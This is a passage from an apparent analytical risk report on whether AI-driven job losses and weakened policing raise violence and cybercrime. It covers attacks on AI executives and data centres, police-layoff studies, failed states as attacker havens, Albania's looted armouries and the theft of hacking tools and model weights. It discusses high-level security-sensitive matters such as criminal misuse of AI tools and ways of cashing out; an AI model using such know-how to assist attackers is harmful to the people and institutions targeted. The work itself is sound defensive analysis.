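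The Swing Riots, which began in England in 1830, are a closer parallel to job losses caused by a machine. Threshing had given farm workers much of their winter work until landowners began using machines for it. Workers burned barns and smashed threshing machines across the south and east of the country.

Caprettini and Voth, in *Rage against the Machines* (2020), used newspaper advertisements to identify parishes with threshing machines and found that these parishes were about twice as likely to have riots. Because unpopular or badly run farms might have attracted both machines and riots, Caprettini and Voth also compared areas by whether the soil was good for wheat, the crop the early machines handled best, and the link remained. It was weaker near manufacturing towns, where workers had other options, and stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land that poor families relied on.

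The Swing riots of 1830 suggest that people may attack the machines they blame when they have no other work and no other way to object. Most farm workers at the time couldn't vote, and trade unions had little power. Modern workers have more alternatives and are less likely to live near the machine that replaced them.

### Attacks on AI companies and their supporters in 2026

In April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". US prosecutors say that four days later a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. He then allegedly walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he planned to burn it down and kill anyone inside. According to *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the journal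 of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, he was carrying kerosene and a list of the home addresses of AI executives and investors.

Unemployment does not explain either incident well. The note in Indianapolis was about data centres, and investigators found online writings in which the Texan warned that AI would probably cause human extinction. His mental health also came up in court in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

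Hostility has continued since then. In September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). The same month, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials. The Soufan Center (2026), a US security research group, finds threats of physical sabotage against data centres online more often than any other violent threat.

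Arrests are a poor measure of violence. US police had arrested at least 37 people protesting against data centres by early August, but most had acted peacefully and broken only minor rules, according to *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026). Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Mauro Lubrano, two researchers on anti-technology extremism, warned in The National (2026) against treating organised opposition to data centres as extremism. Counting every protester as a potential attacker would greatly overstate the risk.

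*Beyond Misuse* gives reasons to expect job losses to add to this violence. People who lose a job to a machine can lose status as well as income, since being replaced implies that their skill was never worth much. AI is also spreading faster than retraining and labour laws can adapt, so people may conclude that nobody will help them. When no particular person made the decision that hurt them, they may attack visible targets such as executives, councillors and buildings.

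Hundreds of millions of people have these grievances, and almost none of them attack anyone. *Beyond Misuse* counts fewer than a handful of alleged attackers motivated by AI, as of April. It treats grievance as necessary for such violence but not sufficient, and it does not test the theory or try to forecast attacks. The theory may therefore help identify likely targets, but it cannot show how much hardship raises the risk of violence.

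People's beliefs about AI and jobs may matter more than actual job losses. The Soufan Center (2025) made this point after finding many online calls to destroy data centres before the centres could destroy people's livelihoods. If so, an employer that blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway could increase the risk to AI companies. Assessors should follow public announcements and opinion polls as well as employment data.

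Most of these attacks need little technical skill, so AI would add little to them. It could help more with finding addresses, writing large numbers of threats or sabotaging a data centre's control systems. *Beyond Misuse* also describes a risk from insiders, including displaced workers and AI researchers who have come to believe their work is wrong.

### Whether AI wealth would act like oil wealth

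Oil has the most consistent link with conflict in the meta-analysis, and the usual explanation is that it produces a lot of money with few workers. AI might do the same, and if profits go mainly to the owners of chips and models while wages stagnate, potential recruits would have less to lose and there would be more wealth to seize. This is an untested inference from research on oil, and it fails in several places.

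The biggest difference between oil and data centres is how hard the wealth is to steal. An armed group can tap a pipeline or extort money from an oil town. A group that captured a data centre would need electricity, engineers, network connections and paying customers before it earned anything. Commercial mines are a better comparison because they also need specialists to run them. Blair and colleagues found no effect of the prices of commercially mined minerals on conflict, but they warn that this result comes from only four estimates.

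Research on 132 countries by Andersen and colleagues (2022), cited by Ciccone, found that higher oil prices escalated conflict where the oil was on land but reduced it where the oil was offshore. Rebels have trouble reaching an offshore platform, while the government still collects the revenue and can spend it on police or public services. Most AI wealth is more like offshore oil, because a displaced call-centre worker in Manila cannot easily seize the profits of a company in California.

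Some parts of the AI industry are easier to loot. AI chips are small, valuable and resellable. The file containing a trained model's parameters can be worth a great deal, and a thief can copy it, although running a large model takes expensive hardware. Ransomware gangs can also extort AI companies without controlling any territory. The analogy is therefore a reason to expect more theft and extortion aimed at AI companies, but it gives little reason to expect a war over data centres.

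The incentive to seize the government would be stronger in a fragile state that relied on a few data centres for much of its tax revenue, because control of the government would bring control of the money, as it does in some oil states. The Colombian evidence suggests that where armed groups already operated, they could also target local governments whose budgets had grown because of data centres.

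### How much to change each motive

The evidence supports different multipliers for different motives. Each multiplier is the number of people willing to take part, relative to a normal year in the same country.

| Motive | Scenarios A to C | Scenario D |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for taking part | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.6 after a new income shock; best guess 1.3 |
| Anger over lost services | 1.0 without cuts; 1.3 to 2 for unrest of all kinds in C | No reliable estimate |
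| Anger at AI | Count expected attacks instead of using a multiplier | Same |
| Wish to kill many people | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Two findings support the best guess for paid participation in D. The Liberian programme reduced recruitment activity by 24%, and reversing that reduction would mean an increase of about 32%. Ciccone's estimate implies that the risk of civil war rises 30% after a one-standard-deviation fall in farm prices, and a fall twice as large would give the upper figure of 1.6. The two findings match closely partly by luck, since one study measured individual behaviour and the other the outbreak of wars.

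In a capable state, only the people who lose income would respond in this way. If they made up 10% to 20% of potential recruits and each became 32% more likely to join, the multiplier would be 1.03 to 1.06. Even that is too high for a country where no armed groups are hiring. The more realistic concern is that they would take paid online work, such as running fake accounts, for a foreign government or a domestic political group.

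Assessing violence driven by anger at AI needs a different method because there are only a handful of alleged attackers, so one extra case could double a ratio without being evidence of a trend. An assessor could start with the number of serious attacks in 2026 and test what would happen with two to five times as many. That range is a judgement, but attacks on AI companies deserve their own scenario because there are few targets and some are hard to replace.

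The desire to kill large numbers of people should stay close to its baseline during economic hardship. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, counted 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the US in 2025 with links to extremist movements, online radicalisation or similar causes. According to ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), attackers linked to the Islamic State caused the most deaths, mainly in the New Year's Day attack in New Orleans that killed 14 people. There is little sign that a rise in unemployment would produce many more attackers of this kind. AI could still make each attacker more dangerous, and the estimates of how likely attacks are to succeed and how much damage they would do should include that effect.

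## Estimating what weaker policing does to attack rates

How much the cuts to police and other services in scenario C add to misuse depends on what those services were preventing. Street patrols don't stop phishing emails, and most online criminals never meet a police officer. But governments also arrest hackers, shut down services that criminals rent from one another and warn companies about intruders, and budget cuts can end any of that work.

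### What enforcement does to each term

| Activity | How it lowers risk | Term that rises if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | People who fear arrest never start | Number of actors |
| Arrest and imprisonment | Active offenders stop partway through the year | Attempts per actor |
| Shutting down criminal services | Attackers lose their tools until they find others | Attempts per actor |
| Warning targets | Victims remove an intruder before the damage starts | Chance of success |

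Most research on policing counts crimes, so it cannot separate the people whom police deter from the people they lock up. An assessor can avoid double counting by applying the whole effect of police numbers to attempts per actor and keeping the number of actors estimated from job losses.

### Gradual cuts

Early studies often found that police numbers made little difference to crime. One reason is that cities hire officers when they expect crime to rise, which makes the officers look ineffective. In *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, Chalfin and McCrary (2015) found that errors in the police counts were another reason. FBI figures show New York losing about a quarter of its officers in 2003 and rehiring most of them a year later, but the police department's own records show no such drop.

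Chalfin and McCrary corrected for these errors by comparing two separate counts of officers in 242 cities from 1960 to 2010, which made the estimated effect of police four or five times larger. They estimate that a 10% cut in officers raises violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by about 1.7%. A typical city in their data has 4 violent crimes and 24 property crimes per officer each year, so each officer prevents roughly 1.4 violent crimes and 4 property crimes a year. The true effects could be somewhat larger, since the correction does not remove the bias from cities hiring ahead of a crime wave.

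### Sudden layoffs in Newark

Newark, New Jersey, laid off 13% of its police force on a single day in 2010 because of a budget shortfall. Jersey City avoided layoffs by giving its officers a smaller raise and charging them more for prescriptions. *The Effect of Police Layoffs on Crime* (Piza and Chillar, 2020) compared monthly crime in the two cities from 2006 to 2015 and linked the layoffs to about 110 extra violent crimes and 100 extra property crimes a month.

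Newark dismissed 167 officers, and the increase in crime works out to about 8 more violent crimes and 7 more property crimes a year for each officer lost. That is nearly six times the effect on violent crime that Chalfin and McCrary's averages would predict, and less than twice the predicted effect on property crime.

The layoffs probably don't explain all of the extra crime. Newark hired no officers between 2012 and 2015 and kept losing existing ones, while Jersey City added some, so crime rates in the two cities might have diverged even without the layoffs. Still, there is reason to expect layoffs to do more damage than the same number of retirements. *Layoffs* (1982), an article on earlier police job cuts in Newark, found that the cuts stripped the department of its younger members, discouraged good work among those who stayed and led to a long conflict.

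The remaining officers also have to decide which crimes to neglect. In four New Jersey cities with deep police cuts, arrests fell most for the least serious offences, according to the Associated Press's *New Jersey Police layoffs reduce arrests for minor offenses*. An online fraud that costs its victim a few hundred dollars would probably be among the first cases police stopped pursuing.

### When the police disappear

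Brazil's constitution forbids its patrol police to strike, but they sometimes do. In February 2017 they stopped work in the state of Espírito Santo, which normally had about 6 homicides a day. Bachett and Caruso (2025), in *Greves policiais*, report 8 homicides on the first Saturday, 17 on the Sunday and 43 on the Monday. People looted shops, buses stopped running, and the police unit for stolen vehicles registered 200 cases in 24 hours. Over the strike's 22 days, official bodies and the detectives' union counted between 210 and 224 homicides, at least 1.6 times the usual number, and the state's economy lost 2.4 billion reais.

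Daily life in wealthier districts hardly changed until the Monday. Bachett and Caruso argue that people needed time to realise that nobody would answer an emergency call, and that videos of the looting spread the news. Fear of the police may therefore last for a few days after they stop working, then disappear quickly. Residents also suspected that death squads linked to the strikers had carried out some of the killings, so lost deterrence may not explain the whole increase.

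The Espírito Santo strike was unusually violent. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) examined 29 strikes by Brazil's patrol police and found that homicides rose by 45% on average. *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) also found an increase during a 2020 strike in the state of Ceará. In the parts of the state capital that rival gangs were fighting over, suspected gang members accounted for about 70% of the additional deaths. Mancha's explanation is that when the police leave, each gang has a reason to attack before its rival does.

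An assessor shouldn't apply the 45% figure to hacking or fraud, because online criminals have no streets to fight over. An assessor also can't estimate the effect of a 10% police cut by taking a tenth of the effect of a strike, because a strike sets off gang wars that a small cut might not.

Mancha also looked at 194 strikes by the separate police force that investigates crimes and found no significant change in homicides. These strikes are too short to show how weaker policing would affect online crime, which is policed almost entirely through investigation. A hacking case can take months or years, so a criminal would hardly notice if investigators stopped work for a few weeks.

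### How much deterrence there is to lose online

In England and Wales, about 1 in 1,000 cases of fraud or computer misuse leads to a charge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Justice System Failing Cybercrime Victims, Cyber Helpline Finds*. SecureWorld (2024) reports that victims of cybercrime are seven times less likely than victims of offline crime to see an offender charged. Both figures come from The Cyber Helpline, a charity that supports victims. An older estimate by Third Way, a US think tank, is similar, with an enforcement rate below 1% for cybercrime and nearly 20% for property crime.

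These rates are rough because victims in England and Wales report only about a third of cybercrimes, and the US National Academies found that nobody properly coordinates the country's cybercrime statistics (Fuller, 2025, *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data*).

Online offenders commit many crimes, so even a 1-in-1,000 risk of being charged for each one could deter them. If the risks were independent, someone who committed 100 frauds a year would have about a 10% chance of being charged within the year. Halving the police effort would reduce that to about 5%. The real chance is probably lower, because one arrest often settles several cases.

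Halving the risk of arrest is worth about $2,300 a year to the hypothetical worker considered earlier, who would lose $50,000 if arrested. That is a small incentive compared with losing a salary. The incentive would be close to zero for a gang in a country that tolerates attacks on foreigners, because local police would not have arrested its members anyway.

Beginners may be easier to deter than these numbers suggest, because many don't know the actual risk. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people that it is illegal to pay for attacks that knock websites offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on the campaign, which cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished soon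 after the adverts ended, and similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

Many of the people drawn in by job loss would also be beginners, so a government that cancelled such a campaign to save money could lose more deterrence than you would expect from its small budget.

### What happens when police shut down a criminal service

The websites in those adverts are called booters. For a few dollars a month, they flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Their customers need almost no skill, so shutting down one site can take away the means of attack from many people at once.

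In December 2022, police in several countries seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Vu and colleagues found that worldwide attacks fell by 20–40%. More than half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but they had lost 80–90% of their visitors. A second round of seizures five months later had little effect on the number of attacks. Some operators left the business, and customers began to see it as riskier, but the overall drop in attacks lasted six weeks at most. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that an earlier FBI operation against 15 sites also reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

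A 20–40% reduction in attacks for six weeks is a 2–5% reduction over a year, so attacks would rise by about that much if a government stopped carrying out one successful operation a year. The benefit might not grow in proportion to the number of operations, given how little the second round achieved.

Ransomware services might recover more slowly, because a gang has to trust its supplier with a share of large ransoms. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported that ransom payments fell by about 35% in 2024, when police disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware services. More victims were also refusing to pay, so policing does not explain the whole drop.

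### Why a small unit can matter more than many patrol officers

Since late 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has warned organisations when ransomware attackers are inside their networks or preparing to strike. It sent more than 2,100 warnings in 2024, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that a single employee, David Stern, sent all of them. Stern resigned in December 2025 after the government ordered him to move to a different agency in Boston or leave.

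CISA estimates that 4,300 warnings saved victims more than $9 billion, or about $2.1 million per warning. The agency is judging its own success, and its estimate seems to assume that most of the attacks would have gone ahead. SaferAI's more cautious ransomware figures imply that an attacker who has already got in has a 10.7% chance of completing the attack, and that a completed attack costs about $0.8 million. If every warning stopped the intruder, 2,100 warnings would prevent about 225 successful attacks and $180 million in damage a year.

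Chalfin and McCrary estimate that an average police officer costs $130,000 a year and saves crime victims about $212,000. By that estimate, the warnings prevented as much damage as roughly 850 officers. If only one warning in ten worked, they would still have prevented as much as about 85 officers.

Stern relied on tips from security companies, researchers and intelligence agencies to produce the warnings. Cybersecurity Dive's sources said that much of this help depended on his personal relationships, and that some partners were reconsidering how to work with CISA. The agency says the programme continues, and one source said CISA was preparing several people to take over. The damage therefore depends on how quickly others can rebuild those relationships.

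Small units are also easy to cut without anyone noticing. Britain's 2023 fraud strategy reported that fraud made up over 40% of crime but received less than 1% of police resources. The Cyber Helpline's *The UK Justice System is Failing Cybercrime Victims* (2024) applies these figures to cybercrime, which overlaps with fraud but isn't identical to it. A force of 10,000 officers with 60 online fraud investigators could close that whole unit and shrink by only 0.6%. This would not trigger Scenario C's indicator, a 10% fall in police numbers. An assessor should count specialist staff separately and check how many tasks depend on one or two people.

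### US cyber-defence cuts in 2025 and 2026

CISA had about 3,732 funded positions in spring 2025, when the government proposed cutting them to 2,649 (Federal News Network, *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions*, 2025). By August 2026, nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or lost their jobs. Members of Congress then asked a government watchdog to investigate the effects, saying little was known about them (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026).

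The agency has since begun to rebuild. In September, about 250 prospective employees were awaiting clearance, with operational and regional teams taking priority (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). They would replace about a quarter of the people who left. But the president's proposed 2027 budget would cut another $700 million, which could lead to 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*).

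Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traces these cuts to President Trump's anger at a former CISA director who had called the 2020 election secure. A shortage of tax revenue did not cause them, so a country can have some of scenario C's weaknesses while its economy and tax receipts are growing.

CISA's losses mainly affect attackers' chance of success and the damage they do, because CISA does not arrest anyone. The FBI handles investigations, but it has moved agents to other work. Figures that Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025 showed nearly a quarter of its agents working on immigration enforcement, but not how many came from cybercrime teams. Meanwhile, the FBI's caseload has grown. It received more than a million online crime complaints in 2025, and reported losses rose 26% in a year to $20.87 billion (TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*).

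### What AI companies can do without the police

AI companies can see some crimes that police cannot. In August 2025 Anthropic said it had banned a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Three months later it reported stopping a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the tool against about 30 targets. It banned the accounts over ten days, warned affected organisations and gave information to the authorities. In detecting the attacks and warning the victims, Anthropic did part of the work of a cybercrime unit.

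Banning an account takes away the attacker's AI but leaves the attacker free. Even a perfect system of bans could therefore only reduce the risk to what it would be without AI, whereas an arrest can reduce it further. AI companies also cannot seize servers, freeze stolen money or search a suspect's home.

Bans are far from perfect, too. In *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, Janus (2026), a researcher at an AI security company, describes how criminals trade stolen AI accounts. Criminals can also run publicly downloadable models on their own computers, where no company can monitor or ban their use. Janus gives the example of PromptLock, ransomware that uses a downloadable OpenAI model to write its attack code. PromptLock turned out to be a university research prototype, but it showed that the method works.

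In the ransomware example, weaker policing would force a company to block more of the harm AI adds just to keep total harm the same. Suppose AI would double the $102 million baseline, but bans block half of the increase, so total expected harm is about $154 million. If weaker policing then raises attempts by 10%, the company would have to block about 64% of the AI-driven increase to keep the total the same. If it raised attempts by more than 50%, even perfect bans would not be enough.

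### Whether AI makes enforcement and defence cheaper

Governments and companies can also use AI to do more with fewer people. In the August 2025 final of a US government competition, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The US Treasury said machine learning helped it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the savings should now be larger.

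An agency that loses a third of its staff can maintain its output if AI makes the remaining staff 50% more productive. A gain that large is plausible for sorting fraud reports, translating messages or searching seized hard drives, but less plausible for persuading a foreign police force to make an arrest. Higher productivity per employee also can't compensate for cuts that leave a unit with no staff.

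Cheaper patches would not necessarily stop the gang in SaferAI's example, because small firms often fail to install patches that already exist. AI would help these firms most if it installed updates automatically or if their software suppliers did so. Attackers are also using AI, so defenders need to improve faster than they do to reduce the risk.

Poor agencies may also be slow to benefit from AI. A police force short of money might be unable to buy the tools or hire anyone who can use them. An assessor should give an agency credit only for AI it already uses, not for savings it hopes to make.

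### How much to change attempts and success

The evidence supports modest multipliers for online crime.

| Change | Where it matters | Term | Range | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police numbers fall 10% over several years | Attackers' country | Attempts | 1.0 to 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Police numbers fall 10% through sudden layoffs | Attackers' country | Attempts | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.03 |
| Yearly operations against criminal services end | Wherever police can reach the services | Attempts | 1.02 to 1.05 | 1.03 |
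| A ransomware warning unit closes | Victims' country | Chance of success | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.05 |

The first two best guesses are based on property crime, which resembles online fraud more than violent crime does. Chalfin and McCrary's property figure implies 1.02 for a 10% cut, and the larger effect in Newark implies 1.03. Both could be too high for online crime, because patrol officers do little to prevent it. The third row assumes that other criminal services respond as booters did.

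The estimate for the warning unit starts from the 225 attacks that CISA's warnings might have prevented in 2024. The FBI received 3,156 ransomware complaints that year, so another 225 would have been an increase of about 7%. Many victims never report an attack, which would make the true percentage smaller, but the intruders CISA warned about may have been more likely to succeed than SaferAI's average gang, which would make it larger.

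If sudden police layoffs, the end of takedowns and the loss of a warning unit all affected the same type of attack, their best-guess multipliers would combine to about 1.11, slightly more than the best guess for a fifth of workers losing their jobs. For the Russian gangs SaferAI describes, however, police layoffs in the victims' country would have a multiplier of 1.

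## Judging what weak and collapsed states offer attackers

Even if losing a tenth of the police raises online crime by only a few per cent, losing all of them might make a country an ideal base for attackers. The US government took this view after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in its security strategy the next year it called failing states a bigger threat than conquering ones. If it was right, scenario D, in which AI arrives in an already fragile state, is the most dangerous of the four. Researchers have tested the idea mainly on terrorism, and they disagree about whether it is correct.

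### Why studies of failed states disagree

*Incubators of Terror* (Piazza, 2008) compared 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 and found that those with chronic state failure were more likely to host groups that committed transnational attacks, to have citizens who took part in such attacks, and to be targets themselves. *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?* (Coggins, 2015) looked at 153 countries from 1999 to 2008 and found that most failing and failed states were not especially prone to terrorism. The exceptions were countries at war or in political collapse, which suffered and produced significantly more of it.

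Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide that a state has failed. Oppenheim (2014), in *When States Fall Apart*, points out that Piazza's measure relies on events such as civil wars, genocides and coups. A country could go decades with unpaid police and no working clinics without any of these events. Piazza's result may therefore mostly reflect the fact that wars produce terrorists, which Coggins found too. Coggins adds that terrorism itself affects many measures of state failure, so a country may be rated as failing partly because of the attacks its rating is meant to explain.

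Oppenheim used a different index, built for the Canadian government, that scores a state's authority, legitimacy and public services separately. Across 188 countries from 1980 to 2006, fragile states were no more likely than average ones to produce international terrorists, and strong autocracies produced the most. Of the 19 attackers on 11 September, 15 were Saudi, and only one, from Lebanon, came from an arguably failed state.

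*State Failure and Transnational Terrorism*, which covers 1995 to 2013, separates attacks by where the attackers came from. Failed states had more transnational terrorism by their own citizens, but they did not send terrorists abroad or attract foreign ones. These attacks also involved more complex logistics, apparently because nobody could stop the preparations. So collapse seems to raise the risk mainly for people inside the country.

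All four studies count terrorist attacks, but someone who attacks over the internet doesn't have to cross a border. An assessor therefore needs to know what kept foreign terrorists out of collapsed states, and whether it would also keep out a gang that attacks online.

### Al-Qaeda's trouble in Somalia

Al-Qaeda sent a team to Somalia in early 1993, two years after its government fell, to look for a base that could replace Afghanistan. US forces later captured some of the team's letters. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Al-Qa’ida’s (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa*, the team faced extortion, betrayal, suspicious residents and clan conflicts it did not understand. On one journey, 80 local men had to guard eight al-Qaeda members. After visiting the training camps, a senior commander suggested holding the courses in Sudan's capital instead, because it would be safer and save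 on transport.

The political scientist Menkhaus argued in 2003 that terrorists prefer what he called quasi-states, which govern badly but do govern. Kenya was his main example. A foreigner in Nairobi could disappear among diplomats, tourists and aid workers, while everyone in a Somali town would know about a new arrival. Kenyan police took bribes, but the country was orderly enough that a terrorist cell did not have to fear kidnappers all the time. Kenya's sovereignty also gave some protection, since a US raid there would have caused a political crisis, whereas Somalia had no government to object.

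The arrest of Suleiman Abdalla, a suspect in the 1998 bombings of two US embassies, partly supports this. Local, Kenyan and American forces caught him in Mogadishu in 2003. Rumours blamed his capture on either a rival of his business partner's clan or the partner himself, who would get to keep the hotel they owned together. But by then Abdalla had lived in Somalia for more than four years without being caught. Menkhaus concluded that collapsed states are most useful for moving people, money and weapons through.

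Somalia did later produce a group that killed people abroad, al-Shabaab, which bombed crowds watching the football World Cup final in Uganda in 2010 and attacked a shopping centre in Nairobi in 2013. Menkhaus and Boucek (2010) warned in *Terrorism Out of Somalia* that the country's violence was spreading through terrorism, piracy, arms deals and human trafficking. Somalia was at war, so al-Shabaab's attacks fit the exception Coggins found. Al-Shabaab's members were also mostly Somalis who knew the clans, and the group set up its own courts and tax collectors, which gave it the order al-Qaeda's visitors had lacked.

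Somali piracy is a closer comparison for ransomware, because pirates also made money from ransoms. They often held a ship for months while they negotiated, so they needed food, fuel, guards and a coast where no rival would steal the hostages. Percy and Shortland (2013), in *The Business of Piracy in Somalia*, argued that pirates benefited from better order on land. According to the Center for Strategic Studies' *CSS Research and Policy Seminar with Bridget Coggins*, Coggins has since studied piracy in Somalia, terrorism in Afghanistan and trafficking in North Korea, and concluded that anarchy makes it hard for such groups to operate.

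### What a safe haven is worth to an online gang

An online gang needs some of the same things as pirates. The table compares three kinds of country where it might set up.

| What the gang needs | Collapsed state | Weak but working state | Capable state that tolerates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and internet | Generators and satellite links | Usually available in cities | Reliable |
| Protection from local criminals | Hired guards, who may sell the gang out | Some policing, plus private guards | Ordinary policing |
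| Protection from arrest | Few police, but foreign forces may act | Bribes to officials | Free, if the victims are foreigners |
| A way to cash out | Few banks; informal money dealers | Banks, casinos and crypto dealers | Banks and crypto dealers |

For attackers, a collapsed state is the worst of the three in most respects. A gang that can choose would probably prefer a country like Russia, where SaferAI's example gang already operates, with a weak but functioning state as its second choice.

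A simple calculation shows how much protection from police could increase a gang's attempts. Suppose police have a 30% chance of shutting down an unprotected gang in any year, on average halfway through it. The gang would then work for an average of 85% of the first year, so moving somewhere completely safe would raise its attempts that year by about 18%. Over five years, a completely safe gang would make about 2.1 times as many attempts, because the unprotected gang would work for an average of only 2.4 of those years.

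For scenario D, a reasonable multiplier on attempts is therefore 1.0 to 1.2 in a one-year assessment, and up to about 2 for a model that people will use for five years. The 30% is an assumption, and the estimate is probably high because it ignores new gangs that replace the ones police shut down. It applies only to gangs that gain new protection, so the multiplier for gangs in Russia is 1.

### How Albania lost control of its armouries

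Collapse can also put a state's weapons into other people's hands. Albania in 1997 is the clearest case. Its collapse began when people lost their savings, while the economy was growing by about 9% a year.

*The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Jarvis, 2000) describes how investment companies paid early depositors with money from later ones. By the autumn of 1996, one scheme was offering to triple people's money in three months. About two-thirds of the population had invested. Some people sold their houses to invest, and farmers sold their livestock. The companies owed $1.2 billion, almost half the country's yearly output.

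The government had reasons not to step in. Several companies had paid for the ruling party's election campaign, and senior officials often attended company events. After the IMF and World Bank warned about the schemes, the finance ministry waited until October to tell the public, and then wrongly suggested that the companies with real investments were sound.

The first scheme defaulted on 19 November 1996. Two went bankrupt in January, which set off riots, and the others soon stopped paying. By March the government had lost control of the south, and many soldiers and police had deserted. Crowds looted the army's weapons stores. People also burned customs posts and tax offices, which cut off the revenue the government needed to restore order. About 2,000 people died.

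Jarvis puts the number of weapons looted in Albania at 1 million. Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania's past* gives a later government count of 549,775, along with 839 million pieces of ammunition. Even the lower number amounts to about one gun for every six Albanians.

Many of the guns went north to Kosovo, where ethnic Albanians were preparing to fight Serbian rule. In the Small Arms Survey's *Kosovo and the Gun*, nine of 15 former Kosovo Liberation Army members interviewed named Albania as the most important source of weapons after 1997. One described groups of up to 300 people crossing the mountains with rifles on their backs and on donkeys. The Small Arms Survey estimates that the force had 32,000 to 40,000 weapons by 1999. Even if all of them came from the looted stores, they would be only about 7% of the weapons looted, so a small share was enough to arm a rebel army.

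Order returned fairly quickly. A new government took office within months, and Jarvis expected little lasting damage to the economy. But Albania had recovered only about 41% of the stolen weapons by 2005, and police in Tirana were still finding arsenals that contained them in 2021. An assessor who treats fragility as multiplying risk only during the crisis would miss this, because stolen tools can stay in circulation long after jobs and policing have recovered.

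### What people might loot in the AI era

Rifles spread from Albania because anyone could carry one, use it after a little practice and sell it across a border. The things people worry about losing in the AI era differ from rifles in all three ways.

| Item | Can a looter carry or copy it? | What it takes to use | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Carry | Ammunition and a little practice | Decades |
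| AI chips | Carry | Power, cooling and engineers | A few years |
| Model weights | Copy without limit | Suitable hardware | Until a free model is as good |
| State hacking tools | Copy without limit | Some skill and an unpatched target | Until most targets install the patch |
| Laboratory stocks | Carry | Training, equipment and often cold storage | Days to years |

State hacking tools are the closest equivalent to rifles. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. A month later, attackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations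 had not installed it.

The NSA's tools leaked from one of the strongest states in the world, so a leak like this doesn't require a collapse. But unpaid staff and failing security would make one more likely, and dozens of governments now buy or build hacking tools. AI might also help a thief understand and adapt a stolen tool without help from its developers, which would make stolen code somewhat easier for non-experts to use.

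Fragile states rarely hold the weights, or trained parameters, of a leading company's model, and criminals can already download capable models for free. If weights were stolen, they would spread even faster than guns because one theft could supply everyone, and governments could not recover the copies through an amnesty. The theft would matter most if the model were far better than the free ones or lacked safety training.

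Stolen AI chips are harder to use than to sell. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type from 2023, can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly eight times the average power use of an American home. So most stolen chips would probably end up with a buyer in a functioning state.

Looters have mostly shown little interest in dangerous laboratory material. At Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear site in 2003, villagers emptied uranium out of barrels to store water in them. In Sudan in 2023, fighters threw the staff out of the national public health laboratory, and the World Health Organization warned of a serious biological risk because the building held samples of measles, polio and cholera. No known outbreak resulted.

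Albania had about 16 tons of chemical weapons from the communist period. Arms Control Wonk's *Qafëmollë* (2013) recounts how the government announced in 2002 that it had found them in a bunker, and how the US paid to destroy them by 2007. They appear to have survived the looting of 1997, perhaps because so few people knew about them. The risk from such material depends on whether a knowledgeable buyer finds it before it is secured. The case of the Soviet weapons scientists showed that such people are rare even in bad times, but AI advice could help more looters recognise what they have found.

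Government data may be an overlooked resource for attackers when a state collapses. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, they captured devices that US forces had used to identify Afghans by their fingerprints, eyes and faces. A list of a fallen government's employees is dangerous even without AI, but AI makes it quicker to match the names with photographs, relatives and addresses.

### Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia

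South-East Asia's scam industry is the largest known case of organised online crime in weakly governed places. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be being forced to run online scams. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in 2025 that the region's scam centres made just under $40 billion a year in profit. That is about $180,000 per coerced worker, but the true figure must be lower because the profits also come from other countries and from the work of willing staff.

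Many compounds specialise in a fraud in which a worker poses as a possible partner or friend, chats with the victim for weeks and then recommends a fake cryptocurrency investment. This takes a lot of staff, and the operators house them in dormitories behind fences, watched by guards.

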